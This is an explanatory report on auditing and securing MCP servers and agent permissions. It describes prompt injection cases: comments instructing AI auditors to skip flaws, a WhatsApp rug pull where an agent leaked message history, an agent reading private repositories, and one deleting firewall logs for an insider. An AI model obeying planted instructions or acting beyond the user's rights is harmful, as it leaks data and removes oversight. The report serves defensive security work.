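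Showing that a flaw can be exploited may not require a person. VIPER-MCP already has an agent try to exploit the flaws it finds. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec's publication that a real exploit is "basically job done for an engineer", who can verify the report at once. Deciding whether an exploitable flaw matters is harder to automate, because the answer depends on the project's promises to its users.

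### Misleading the auditor

A language model that audits a tool has to read text that the tool's developer wrote, so a malicious developer could add a code comment instructing any AI reviewer to ignore a function or declare the audit complete. Yang and colleagues treat this as a threat to the scanner itself. They instruct the model to regard everything it reads as data and never to drop a finding because of instructions in a file. In case the model is deceived anyway, they also prevent it from reading files outside the project and prevent text in a file from adding tasks or ending the scan.

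These restrictions protect the computer that runs the scan, but they can't guarantee a correct verdict, because the model still reads the attacker's text when it judges the code.

Labels and explanations can influence people too. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two repairs for each of four real flaws. They then told participants that a person had written one repair and a language model the other, although language models had written both, and let them choose again. Most participants ignored the label, but those who changed their minds tended to switch to the supposedly human repair. Participants also favoured repairs with clear explanations of how they fixed the flaw.

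The experiment concerned repairs, and most participants were students, but an auditor who sees that a tool comes from GitHub or Google might similarly give it the benefit of the doubt. A human audit is still a useful second check, because a person would probably find an instruction aimed at a language model suspicious.

### Answering for the release

A human auditor has a reason to be careful because the company can dismiss an auditor who approves a dangerous tool without examining it. The company can't discipline a model this way. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer will be responsible for the security of a covered product whether a person or a model examined the code, so someone at the company has to decide whether the examination was good enough.

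This is a good reason to have a named person who can stop a release, but that person doesn't necessarily have to read every line. Someone who signs without understanding the evidence adds no protection, like a user who habitually clicks "allow".

### How many flaws people find

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites this study for the point that manual review can be too expensive to be practical, because it may take several people to find one flaw.

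*Less is More* (2022) describes an experiment in which 150 participants reviewed code with two planted flaws. Of these, 37% found one flaw and 53% found the other. Participants told to look for security problems did better, so a dedicated security auditor might beat these averages. The rates also depend heavily on which flaws the researchers planted.

If each reviewer has a probability p of finding a flaw, and they work independently, the chance that all n reviewers miss it is:

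(1 − p)ⁿ

If each reviewer independently has a 37% chance of finding a flaw, two reviewers will both miss it 40% of the time, and it takes five to bring this down to about 10%. If the chance is 53%, three are enough. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because a flaw that one person finds hard to see is often hard for others to see too.

Reviewers also get tired. MacIver (2016), a programmer summarising a book's findings on code review, writes that reviewers become much less effective as a review approaches an hour, and that a person can usefully review at most about 200 lines. He isn't sure whether taking a break solves the problem.

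At 200 lines an hour, one person would take 20 hours to review a server with 4,000 lines of code. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) puts the cost of a professional penetration tester at $60 an hour, so the review would cost $1,200 with one reviewer and $6,000 with five. VIPER-MCP averaged about 15 minutes per server.

In *Source Code Review*, however, OWASP criticizes manual review as slow, expensive and hard to repeat, and doubts that it finds serious flaws that a good test from outside would miss. The git server is a counterexample, because Cyata's researcher found its first flaw just by reading the code. But reviewers often miss flaws too. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) examines security defects that got past reviewers in Chromium OS, an operating system project started by Google.

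All this evidence comes from ordinary software. An auditor of an MCP server also has to judge how a model will interpret the tool definitions and how the tools might combine, which could make flaws harder to find.

### Turning a general model into an auditor

In June 2026, Yang and colleagues, security researchers at Tencent, published a framework called AI-Infra-Guard. It divides an agent system into four layers (the infrastructure, the tools, the agent's behaviour and the underlying model) and tests each in a different way. To audit MCP servers, it uses an existing general-purpose language model inside a harness, a program that gives the model tasks, tools and limits.

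If the source code is available, the model audits it in three stages. It identifies what the project does, then looks for flaws, then reviews its findings to remove false alarms. At each stage it selects what to examine, opens or searches a file, processes the result and repeats, up to a fixed number of times. When the record of its work becomes too long, the harness summarises the older parts, so the model can audit more code than would fit in its context. The harness can also assign different models to different jobs, using a cheap one for sorting and a stronger one for assessing flaws.

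The model's ten rules are written in plain language. Each one defines a problem, such as command injection or tool poisoning, describes the code that suggests it, and lists cases the model must not report. These exceptions take up much of the text because the most common mistake language models make as auditors is reporting too much.

Another rule requires the model to report only flaws that an attacker can trigger over a network and to discard or downgrade the rest. This removes a lot of noise, but it could lead the model to play down flaws like those in Anthropic's filesystem server, which an attacker reaches through text that the agent reads.

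If the server is live and its code is unavailable, the model lists the tools, sends them hostile requests and examines the responses. Under the harness's instructions, it must judge only the response, because the model wrote the attack. For example, a response containing the database's contents proves a vulnerability, but the malicious query alone does not. The model can check for poisoned tool definitions without the code, because the server shows them to every client.

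Yang and colleagues, who developed the A.I.G scanner, give no detection rates for MCP servers. When Zha and colleagues compared A.I.G with SCAN-MCP, analysts confirmed only 37% of A.I.G's reports, though A.I.G also caught real flaws that SCAN-MCP missed.

Yang and colleagues published results for agent skills, keeping the audit instructions the same and changing only the underlying model. The last column in the table is calculated, and shows how many flags would be right in a directory where 10% of skills were risky.

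| Underlying model | Risky skills missed | Harmless skills flagged | Correct flags if 10% of skills were risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3% | 6.6% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.6% | 1.2% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 18.7% | 37% |

The published results look better than this. With GPT-5.5, for example, 93% of the flags were right. But the published rates imply that about 70% of the skills in the test were risky, and a scanner raises fewer false alarms when fewer skills are harmless. Tencent built both the scanner and the benchmark, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

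### AI against human flaw finders

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes a contest on a university network of about 8,000 machines. An AI agent called ARTEMIS placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid flaws, and 82% of its submissions were valid. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run. The AI agents raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces. Several existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, so the harness seems to matter as well as the model.

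ARTEMIS attacked a running network, whereas Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, reads code. In its developers' tests, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs behind a set of recent fixes. Human reviewers had missed every bug in that set, so the result shows that an AI reviewer can catch much of what people miss, but not whether Sashiko would also catch the bugs they usually find.

Language models have also quickly improved at finding software flaws. Their scores on the CyberGym benchmark, which measures this skill, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing one of Anthropic's models.

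### More findings than people can handle

On 8 October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws on its list, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. By 2 November, the list had grown by almost 9,000, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step.

Open-source projects can now choose to skip human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains that projects that enrol receive the model's reports directly. This is faster, but maintainers have to check the reports themselves. Anthropic intends the service for projects that can already keep up with confirmed serious flaws, and acknowledges that many cannot. The Atlantic Council describes maintainers receiving so many reports that they are nearing the limit of their capacity.

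Repairs take longer still. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counts 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 37,966 in total. This comparison makes the repair rate look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 repairs among 5,087 reported findings. The ledger reveals details of a finding only gradually, which may partly explain its lower repair count.

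KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two accounts, finds that some of the criticism is valid and some misreads Anthropic's figures. It also notes that the public figures leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software.

The backlog is growing even on Anthropic's figures. Its disclosure dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 repairs on 22 May (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November the share repaired had risen from 6% to 12%, but unrepaired flaws had increased from 1,499 to 4,458.

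Delay also wastes work. Garrity counted 2 duplicates in the ledger in September and 1,670 in November, and argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. That person could be an attacker, although Garrity knows of attacks using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he attributes to Anthropic.

Most of these flaws are in software that people already use. If a developer audits an official tool before releasing it, the developer can hold it back until the flaws are fixed, so a slow repair delays the release but doesn't expose anyone. Anthropic's git server was already public when Cyata reported its flaws, so its users didn't have this protection.

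### What still needs a person

Having a person read all the code first is now largely a custom. The experiments give little reason to expect one reviewer to find most of the flaws, and a model can do a first reading much more cheaply. Choosing auditors mainly for their experience is also partly a custom, given what Edmundson and colleagues found. A company could learn more by planting known flaws in a tool and counting how many its human or model auditors find.

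A person is still needed when a decision depends on something outside the code. A model could trace and test what the code-hosting server's delete tool does and compare that with the tool's description. But the company has to decide whether it wants agents to delete repositories and how much risk of a leak through public comments it will accept. Someone who knows the project also has to settle disputes like the one over curl, at least until the project has written down what it counts as a vulnerability.

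It also helps to have a person read some of the code that a model has passed, because an attacker who finds wording that deceives the model could use it in every tool the model audits. A human auditor might notice such wording by reading a random sample of those tools, along with any code that deletes or publishes data. The auditor will have more time for this if the model has already removed most of the false alarms.

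The decision to release the tool should also stay with a person outside the team that built it. In Tencent's test, changing the scanner's underlying model reduced the share of harmless skills flagged from 18.7% to 1.2% but increased the share of risky skills missed from 1.0% to 3.6%. A team in a hurry could keep changing models until an inconvenient finding disappeared. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the scanner and see the results of every run.

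## What does a platform's approval of a tool cover, and how long does it stay valid?

A company that submits a remote MCP server to Anthropic or OpenAI supplies the server's address, not its source code. The platform can read the tool definitions and call the tools, but without the code it cannot trace what happens inside them. The company still runs the server after approval and can replace the code at any time.

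### Anthropic's review

Before submitting a server, developers must confirm that they have run every tool themselves and must accept seven policy statements, on subjects such as prompt injection and financial transactions. Anthropic then scans the server automatically for compliance with its policy and, by default, lists it as a Community connector. A person reviews only some submissions.

Anthropic may later consider a connector for the Verified label, and reviewers then run a functional test of each tool. An automatic process selects candidates that seem highly useful to Claude users. Reviewers therefore examine the connectors where a fault would probably affect the most people, but a little-used connector that can delete records may never get this closer review. A Community connector has the same access as any other once a user connects it.

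All connectors have to meet the same criteria. Anthropic lists several that bear on security:

- A tool may not mix reading with writing. Anthropic rejects a catch-all tool that can send any kind of request, even if its description explains which requests are safe.
- Every tool needs a title and an annotation that marks it as read-only or destructive.
- A description has to match what the tool does. It may not contain hidden instructions, interfere with other tools or tell Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere.
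- A connector may not transfer money, cryptocurrency or other financial assets.

Separate tools for reading and writing let an organisation block a connector's writing and keep its reading, and the ban on transfers rules out one kind of harm. The rule on descriptions prohibits tool poisoning, but the automatic scan still has to recognise the poisoned text, and the scanners researchers have tested often miss it. According to an older Anthropic help page, missing annotations accounted for 30% of rejections. A program can detect a missing annotation much more easily than a false one.

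The functional test is limited too, since it checks only that each tool responds successfully to a valid request. Asana's server would probably have passed, because its flaw showed only when someone compared what two customers could see.

Anthropic used to describe Verified connectors in its *Connectors directory* as reviewed "for security, reliability, and compatibility", but it now states there that verification is not a security audit.

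### A review letter on GitHub

Anthropic posted one of its reviews publicly, as issue 25 in the CodeAnt-AI/codeant-cli repository on GitHub. The review covered a server from CodeAnt AI, a company whose software scans and reviews code. The server runs on the user's machine, and the reviewers could read its source code.

They required four changes before they would list the server. Most seriously, four tools for listing, reading and searching files never checked that a requested path stayed inside the working folder, so a path such as `../../etc` could reach files elsewhere on the computer. The server also read access tokens for GitHub and other services from settings it had not declared, opened a browser at start-up if it found no token, and linked to a missing privacy policy.

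The reviewers suggested, as an example fix, rejecting any path that did not begin with the working folder's path. On its own, this check would leave CodeAnt's server open to the neighbouring-folder flaw that Beber found in Anthropic's filesystem server.

The letter shows that a platform's review can find a security flaw, although one letter is little evidence of how often this happens. If CodeAnt's server had been remote, the reviewers would probably have found the missing check only by requesting a forbidden file. Anthropic no longer accepts local servers on their own, so developers have to include them in a plugin, a package that can combine servers with skills and other components.

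### OpenAI's review

OpenAI also calls its listings "plugins", and a plugin may include a remote MCP server. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, developers must verify their identity and supply the server's address, test prompts with expected responses and, if the server requires a login, a demonstration account. OpenAI then "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so a developer or user can't assume a person has examined a given plugin.

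The common reasons for rejection are mostly practical, such as a failed login or a test prompt that produces the wrong result. More important for security, OpenAI also rejects plugins that return personal data their privacy policy doesn't mention, and tells developers to remove passwords, tokens and internal identifiers from results. Otherwise, an attacker could plant instructions that make the agent leak them.

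OpenAI also rejects annotations that don't match the tool's behaviour, and it interprets them strictly. A lookup tool that also writes logs doesn't count as read-only, and a tool that sends messages that can't be unsent counts as destructive. Developers have to justify each annotation in writing, but the justification can't override the label. A developer who calls a tool "functionally read-only" still has to correct the annotation on the server.

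### What happens when an approved tool changes

OpenAI stores a copy of the definitions it has approved. It periodically fetches the server's current list of tools and compares the two. Suppose the developer of a note-taking server makes three changes at once: adding a tool called `create_note`, letting the existing `search` tool accept a folder name, and deleting `archive_note`. OpenAI handles each one differently:

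1. It removes `archive_note` as soon as a scan detects the deletion.
2. It makes `create_note` available only after the tool passes automated checks.
3. It keeps showing the model the old definition of `search` until the new one passes.

If `create_note` passes and the change to `search` does not, users get the new tool and the old definition of `search`. An incomplete check doesn't count as a pass. Until the change passes, the developer has to keep the server working with the old definition, because OpenAI "retains the definition, not a copy of your server implementation".

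Before this continuous review, developers had to submit a new version for review whenever they changed a definition, according to a reply to jbrodriguez in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Continuous review is faster than that stricter procedure, and it may also detect changes that a developer would not have submitted. But a changed definition can now go live without a person reviewing it.

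Anthropic lets developers add, change or remove a connector's tools by updating the server, without resubmitting the connector. However, a reviewer must approve edits to the directory page, including the tool names shown there. Anthropic promises "initial and ongoing reviews" in its policy, but an older version of its *Manage your listing after publishing* stated that there was no scheduled re-review. The current version omits that statement but doesn't describe a schedule. Anthropic checks plugins more closely, scanning the files in each new version and continuing to offer the previous version if the new one fails.

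OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes another protection, for organisations that connect their own choice of server to ChatGPT. ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and their inputs, which an administrator has to update by hand. It shows the administrator what has changed in each definition but doesn't notify them when there are changes to review, so they may only find out when users report errors.

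| What the developer does | Connector in Anthropic's directory | Plugin in OpenAI's directory | Custom server in a ChatGPT workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a tool | Available without resubmission | Available after automated checks | Off until an administrator enables it |
| Rewrites a definition | Takes effect without resubmission | Old definition stays until the new one passes | Old definition stays until an administrator publishes the update |
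| Removes a tool | Disappears without resubmission | Disappears once a scan detects it | Calls may fail until an administrator refreshes the list |
| Changes only the code | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once |

The last row is the same for all three because the developer runs the server. OpenAI warns that server changes take effect before a scan can detect or approve them. The scan compares definitions, so it misses any change that leaves them the same, such as new code behind `search` that sends a copy of every query to another company. But OpenAI requires a new plugin and a full review if the server moves to a different internet host, which makes it harder for an attacker to redirect users to another machine.

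### A tool that changed after the user approved it

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) shows what can happen when a tool's definition changes. The researchers connected an agent to two servers. The user trusted the first, which could read and send WhatsApp messages. The second belonged to an attacker and offered one harmless tool, which returned a random fact.

The user approved the attacker's tool. When the attacker's server started for the second time, it supplied a new description of the tool, which included instructions for sending WhatsApp messages. The agent followed them and sent the user's message history to the attacker through WhatsApp. The agent never called the attacker's tool, so running that server in isolation would not have prevented this.

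The agent's application had asked the user to approve the original tool but gave no notice when the tool's description changed. It asked for confirmation before sending the message, but the window showed what looked like a short greeting, and the user had to scroll sideways to see the rest.

Security researchers call such a change a rug pull. According to *ETDI* (2025), clients miss it because they typically don't check the definition again after the first approval, and they ask for a new approval only if something obvious changes, such as the tool's name. *ETDI* gives the hypothetical example of a wallpaper tool whose developer adds code to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them, without changing the tool's name or version number.

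A tool can become harmful even if its developer is honest. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also includes attackers who compromise a package the server depends on. Even an ordinary update can cause harm. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) sent two versions of GitHub's official server the same request to create a repository, giving only its name. Version 1.4 made the repository private and version 1.3 made it public.

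An agent could therefore write a call for version 1.4, but if the operator rolled back to version 1.3 while the agent waited for the user's approval, the call would reach version 1.3. The user would have approved a private repository and got a public one. Kim and Kang reproduced this mismatch with unmodified copies of both versions, recording the requests instead of creating repositories. When the call explicitly asked for a private repository, both versions requested one.

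### How often tools change

In August 2026, Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the open MCP Registry that had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or internet address, which is about 21% of all servers in the registry. At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared, perhaps often to correct a new entry.

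Most of these changes were probably harmless, and many only reworded a description. The 370 servers that moved to a different internet host are more worrying. Kraishan expects most of those moves were routine too, but neither the registry nor a user's client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the study could not measure changes like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration. Anthropic's directory is separate from this registry, and its connectors may change more or less often.

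In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) installed 16 published servers at fixed versions and sent the same test calls to their 59 tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools (12%) began to respond differently, three of them after the researchers reinstalled the same version. Some of these changes could have come from the other packages a server installs or the online services it calls, which a fixed version number doesn't necessarily hold constant. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a tool's behavior can change without a new release from its developer.

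### Fixing the version

An organisation that runs a server itself can install the version it audited and refuse updates, which would stop a later rug pull by the developer. This doesn't work for a remote server, where the developer chooses the version, and Chen and colleagues' results show that it doesn't fully work for local servers either.

Keeping a tool at one version also keeps that version's flaws. Anyone who had kept Anthropic's filesystem server at a version from before July 2025 would still have both of the flaws Beber found. Someone therefore has to watch for security fixes and examine each new version before installing it.

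Updates cause another problem when they arrive while calls are waiting for approval. Kim and Kang tested six such calls. Under the new version, three would still have created something private, but the other three would have made it public. A rule that only the original version could carry out a call stopped all six. Allowing any version completed all six and made three of the results public. Kim and Kang's own system works out in advance what the new version would do with each call, and it completed the three safe calls and blocked the others. It needs the server's source code and a reviewed description of how that code behaves. Their four descriptions covered 32 official releases, and the system referred three of those releases for further review.

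### Fingerprinting the definitions

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text produces a different code. A client can store the fingerprint of each definition when the user approves it, compute it again at every connection, and ask for a new approval if the two don't match. This would have caught the WhatsApp attack if the user had read the new description before approving it.

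The fingerprint covers only the text of a tool's definition. Kim and Kang found two servers whose behaviour changed while their definitions stayed the same. An older version of the MCP project's git server accepted an input that made it create an unwanted file, and the next version rejected that input. The database server DBHub, supposedly in read-only mode, changed a database in version 0.22.2 but refused the same call in 0.22.6. Both changes were security fixes, but a developer could just as easily make a server less secure, and the fingerprint would still match.

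### Signing releases and messages

A developer can sign a release with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered it since. *ETDI* proposes signing tool definitions, giving them version numbers, and requiring a new approval when a definition changes. An attacker who takes over the download site then couldn't swap in a different definition unnoticed.

But a signature shows only who released something. The developer of the wallpaper tool could sign the harmful version too, and so could an attacker who stole the developer's key. A signature on a tool's definition also doesn't cover the code behind it.

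*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) tested a broader scheme called AttestMCP. It requires each server to hold a signed certificate listing what the server may do, and to authenticate every message. In 847 scenarios, the scheme reduced the attacks' success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% and added about 8 milliseconds per message.

Signing probably accounts for only part of the improvement, because AttestMCP also requires the user's permission before data passes from one server to another. In a separate comparison, asking for permission reduced the success rate of attacks across servers from 61.3% to 31.7%, while the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 94.2% to 87.4%. Maloyan and Namiot used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so the rates may be very different for current models.

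### Attested admission

The scheme that Metere proposed in May 2026 adds a check before the agent uses a server at all. The server publishes a short signed document stating its identity and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. The host then checks the following:

1. A key that the organisation trusts signed the document, and the key has not expired.
2. The organisation allows that key to vouch for the stated class of data.
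3. The class is high enough for the task.
4. The document is valid for this server's internet host, if it names one.

The host also keeps its own list of permitted tools for each server. If the list contains only tools for searching mail and drafting messages, and a planted instruction leads the agent to call a tool that deletes mail, the host blocks the call before anything reaches the network. The host records every decision in a log designed to reveal tampering. A failed check blocks the connection in the strict version of Metere's product but only produces a warning in the open version.

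In the evaluation, the host rejected 31 disguised tool names and 12 invalid documents, and accepted the two valid documents. A small language model then generated 27,025 tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the host rejected them all. This second test adds little evidence, because a correctly written host would reject any number of such attempts. The host accepts only names that exactly match its list, and a model can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

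The handwritten tests were more informative because they showed that, in an earlier version, one server could copy another's valid document and present it as its own. Metere fixed this by letting the signer name the hosts where the document is valid, but a server can still copy a document that names no hosts.

Metere also tried the product on Google's live Gmail server, where the product allowed a listed tool and blocked an unlisted one. Google doesn't publish the signed document that the scheme calls for, so the product used its own signed file. For now, the list of permitted tools is the part of the scheme that an organisation can use with official servers like Google's.

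That list protects against some later changes, because a newly added tool stays blocked until the organisation permits it. But if a permitted tool that used to read mail starts deleting it, its name still matches and the server's identity is still genuine. Metere acknowledges that the scheme doesn't detect such changes and leaves them to separate monitoring.

### Comparing behaviour

Chen and colleagues' program, ProbeID, is one way to monitor approved tools. When an organisation approves a tool, ProbeID sends it a set of test calls and stores the responses. Later it secretly picks some of the same calls, sends them again and compares the new responses with the stored ones, ignoring details that always differ, such as timestamps. If the responses differ too much, ProbeID does not confirm that this is the tool the organisation approved.

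How well this works depends on how many inputs the change affects. If it affects 5% of inputs, 32 randomly chosen calls would miss it about 19% of the time, and 64 calls about 4% of the time. If the new code misbehaves for only one input in 10,000, 64 calls would miss it more than 99% of the time. An attacker who suspects that someone is testing the tool would choose such a rare trigger.

In the experiments, ProbeID's accuracy depended on whether its stored test calls could trigger the change in a tool. For eight tools where they could, ProbeID wrongly accepted a replacement 0.6% of the time, using 32 calls and an exact comparison. For two others, no stored call triggered the change, and ProbeID accepted the replacement every time. In a trial with a complete agent, ProbeID reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 of 16 to 9 of 16.

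ProbeID also checks only a tool's responses, so a search tool that returned the right results while secretly copying each query elsewhere would pass every test. The method needs tools that are safe to call repeatedly, which makes it hard to use on tools that send messages or delete records.

### Auditing again

An auditor can specify in advance which changes end an approval. For the invented code-hosting server, these could include a new tool, a reworded definition, a wider permission, a different internet host, a new owner or an update to a package the server depends on. The platform can detect the first few itself, but it relies on the developer to report changes inside a remote server.

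Auditing only the servers that change most often misses most of the servers whose descriptions later change. Bharti (2026) tracked the open MCP Registry for 89 days in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*. About 11.9% of records changed within 30 days, and the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes. Yet rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 10% of the servers whose descriptions changed later. Roughly half of the servers that changed later were new to the registry and had no history to rank.

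Bharti instead recommends rechecking a server whenever its fingerprint changes, and checking the whole catalogue from time to time. In the last month of the study, this would have meant rechecking about 39 changed descriptions a day. An automated scan could easily handle that many, but a team of human auditors probably could not. This figure counts changes to the registry's descriptions of servers, which are at most 100 characters long. The definitions that models read may change at a different rate.

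Of the two, only the periodic check could catch a change in a remote server's code, and only if it repeats the security tests as well as comparing texts. A platform could ensure these tests are repeated by giving each approval an expiry date, with earlier dates for tools that can delete or publish data. Until the next check, a changed tool's existing permissions determine what it can do.

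## How are minimum permissions chosen and enforced?

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Two of their other principles help put it into practice. A system should deny access unless a rule grants it, and it should check every access, not just the first.

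Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. The developer of a payroll program knows in advance which files it has to open, but an agent picks its tool calls as it works, and may summarise bug reports in the morning and draft a contract in the afternoon. Microsoft therefore advises organisations to build an agent's permissions around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than teams or departments.

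### From a task to a list of permissions

Choosing the permissions takes six steps:

1. **Write down the task.** The description should make clear where the work stops. Microsoft also recommends a named owner for each agent.
2. **List the operations and resources.** "Reads issues in the public repository" is specific enough to turn into a rule, but "uses the code-hosting service" is not.
3. **Deny everything else.** This includes any tool the server gains later.
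4. **Set an expiry date.** After that date, someone has to justify the access again.
5. **Test that denied calls fail.** The tester makes the forbidden calls directly, using the agent's own token. If the tester only runs the agent, the model may never attempt a forbidden call, which leaves the limit untested.
6. **Review what the agent never used.** If a permission doesn't appear in the logs, the owner should consider removing it.

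An agent can keep its access after a token expires. GitHub (2025) supports logins to its remote server with short-lived tokens that renew automatically, and considers these more secure than the personal tokens users create by hand. The short expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but the agent keeps its access as long as the renewals continue, so the approval also needs an end date. Microsoft suggests giving the agent a small permanent role and adding further permissions only for the length of one job.

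Usage logs can also mislead the reviewer. An agent may need a permission only once a year, and an attacker may be exploiting a heavily used one. To recognize these cases, the reviewer needs logs that record the tool's name, the resource, the action and the person the agent was working for.

### What each layer can stop

An organisation can limit an agent at several points between the model and the data.

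| Layer | Example of a rule | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent sees | Offer reading and commenting but not deleting | Use of tools the task doesn't need | Misuse of the remaining tools |
| Arguments | The repository must be the public one | A permitted tool acting on the wrong target | Harmful text in a permitted comment |
| Token | The token covers one repository | Access to anything else with that token | Misuse of that repository |
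| Identity | The service checks both the agent's rights and the user's | An agent doing something for a user who isn't allowed to do it | Misuse of rights they both have |
| Operating system | The server's process can open one folder | Access to other files through a coding flaw | Harm done through a remote service |
| Outgoing connections | The agent's machine can contact only the code-hosting service | Sending data to an attacker's machine | A leak posted on the code-hosting service |

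Limits on arguments can be enforced by the host or by a gateway, a program that inspects traffic between the agent and its servers. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a server can mark an argument for the client to copy into a web request's header, where a gateway can read it without opening the whole message. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a database tool that marks the region where a query should run. Other programs along the route can also read the header, so developers should not mark passwords or tokens this way.

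Excess permissions often come from the account an agent uses. An agent that uses its user's account can do everything the user can, which is how the agent in the GitHub demonstration read private repositories. But an agent with its own account may be able to do things that its user cannot. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to files across a company's devices. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

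The solution is to allow an action only if it passes three checks:

allowed = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's needs

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. The insider's request would have failed the first check, and the GitHub agent's access to private repositories would have failed the third. But the service or gateway has to know which user the agent is working for, and a single shared token doesn't carry that information.

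Operating-system isolation, or sandboxing, protects against flaws in a tool's own checks. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) tested a sandbox called nono on coding agents. The kernel, the part of the operating system that controls access to files and devices, enforces the sandbox's restrictions. The agent cannot lift them during a session, and they also apply to any program it starts. Such a sandbox could have contained the path flaws in Anthropic's filesystem server.

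Gore also built a version of an open-source agent that installs the sandbox, tool limits and a skill scanner with one command. It got an adjusted score of 100% on 23 tests. The tests checked only whether each control worked at a basic level, so the score doesn't show how well the controls would withstand a determined attacker. An organisation also can't use its own sandbox to contain a remote server that another company runs.

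Limiting outgoing connections would not have stopped the leak in the GitHub demonstration, because any agent that works with GitHub must connect to it.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

Suppose the small firm with one public repository and 40 private ones tells its agent to work only in the public one. A stranger then posts an issue asking for a file from a private repository. If the model follows the issue instead of the firm's instruction, the server receives a valid call with a valid token and returns the file. The server can't enforce the firm's instruction because it never receives it.

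Annotations have the same weakness. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that they "aren't enforcement" and recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data.

If the token covers only the public repository, the service checks the token's permissions and rejects the call, however the model words its request and even if the attacker has completely deceived the model. Instructions can still reduce mistakes, and the agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules alongside hard limits.

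Hiding a tool from the model reliably limits an agent only if there is also a permission check on each call. GitHub's server hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover, but GitHub's *PAT Scope Filtering* explains that if the server can't determine the scopes, it logs a warning and shows every tool. This does little harm, because GitHub's own systems still check the token on each call. But that check wouldn't protect an organisation that gave its agent a broad token and relied on hidden tools to restrict it.

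### What MCP requires of tokens and scopes

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification released in July, makes authorisation optional. Its rules cover servers that clients reach over the web. Servers that exchange messages directly with a client on the user's machine take their credentials from their local settings, so the token the user chooses determines what these servers can reach.

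For a remote server that follows the rules, gaining permissions works like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with error 401 and names the scope it needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The user logs in and approves that scope, and the client receives a token.
3. The agent later tries to change a file. The server refuses with error 403 and names the missing scope, `files:write`.
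4. The client asks the user to approve the wider access and tries again with a new token.

GitHub's remote server asks for extra scopes on demand in this way. A server may also use the token's scopes to decide which tools to list.

The client must request each token for a particular server, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. The server also must not pass the client's token on to another service. Without these rules, a malicious weather server could use the token it receives to open the user's mail.

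The client must send the token with every request. The July version also removed sessions, which used to link a series of requests. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that servers and gateways now have to check every call instead of relying on a check at the start. Kale also warns about handles, the short strings that now identify things like a shopping cart from one call to the next. An attacker who obtains a handle through prompt injection could use it like a password. Under the specification's guidance, servers should check on each call that the handle belongs to the caller, so the attack would work only on a server that skips this check or has no login.

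The specification recommends requesting only the scopes an operation needs, but some of its other rules can lead clients to request more. If the server doesn't name a scope in its first refusal, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, which is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use. The Model Context Protocol guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake, and a server that does this can lead the client to request full access from the start. The project defends the rule by arguing that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs and that the user can decide on the consent page. But the same guidance warns that users abandon consent pages that list too many scopes.

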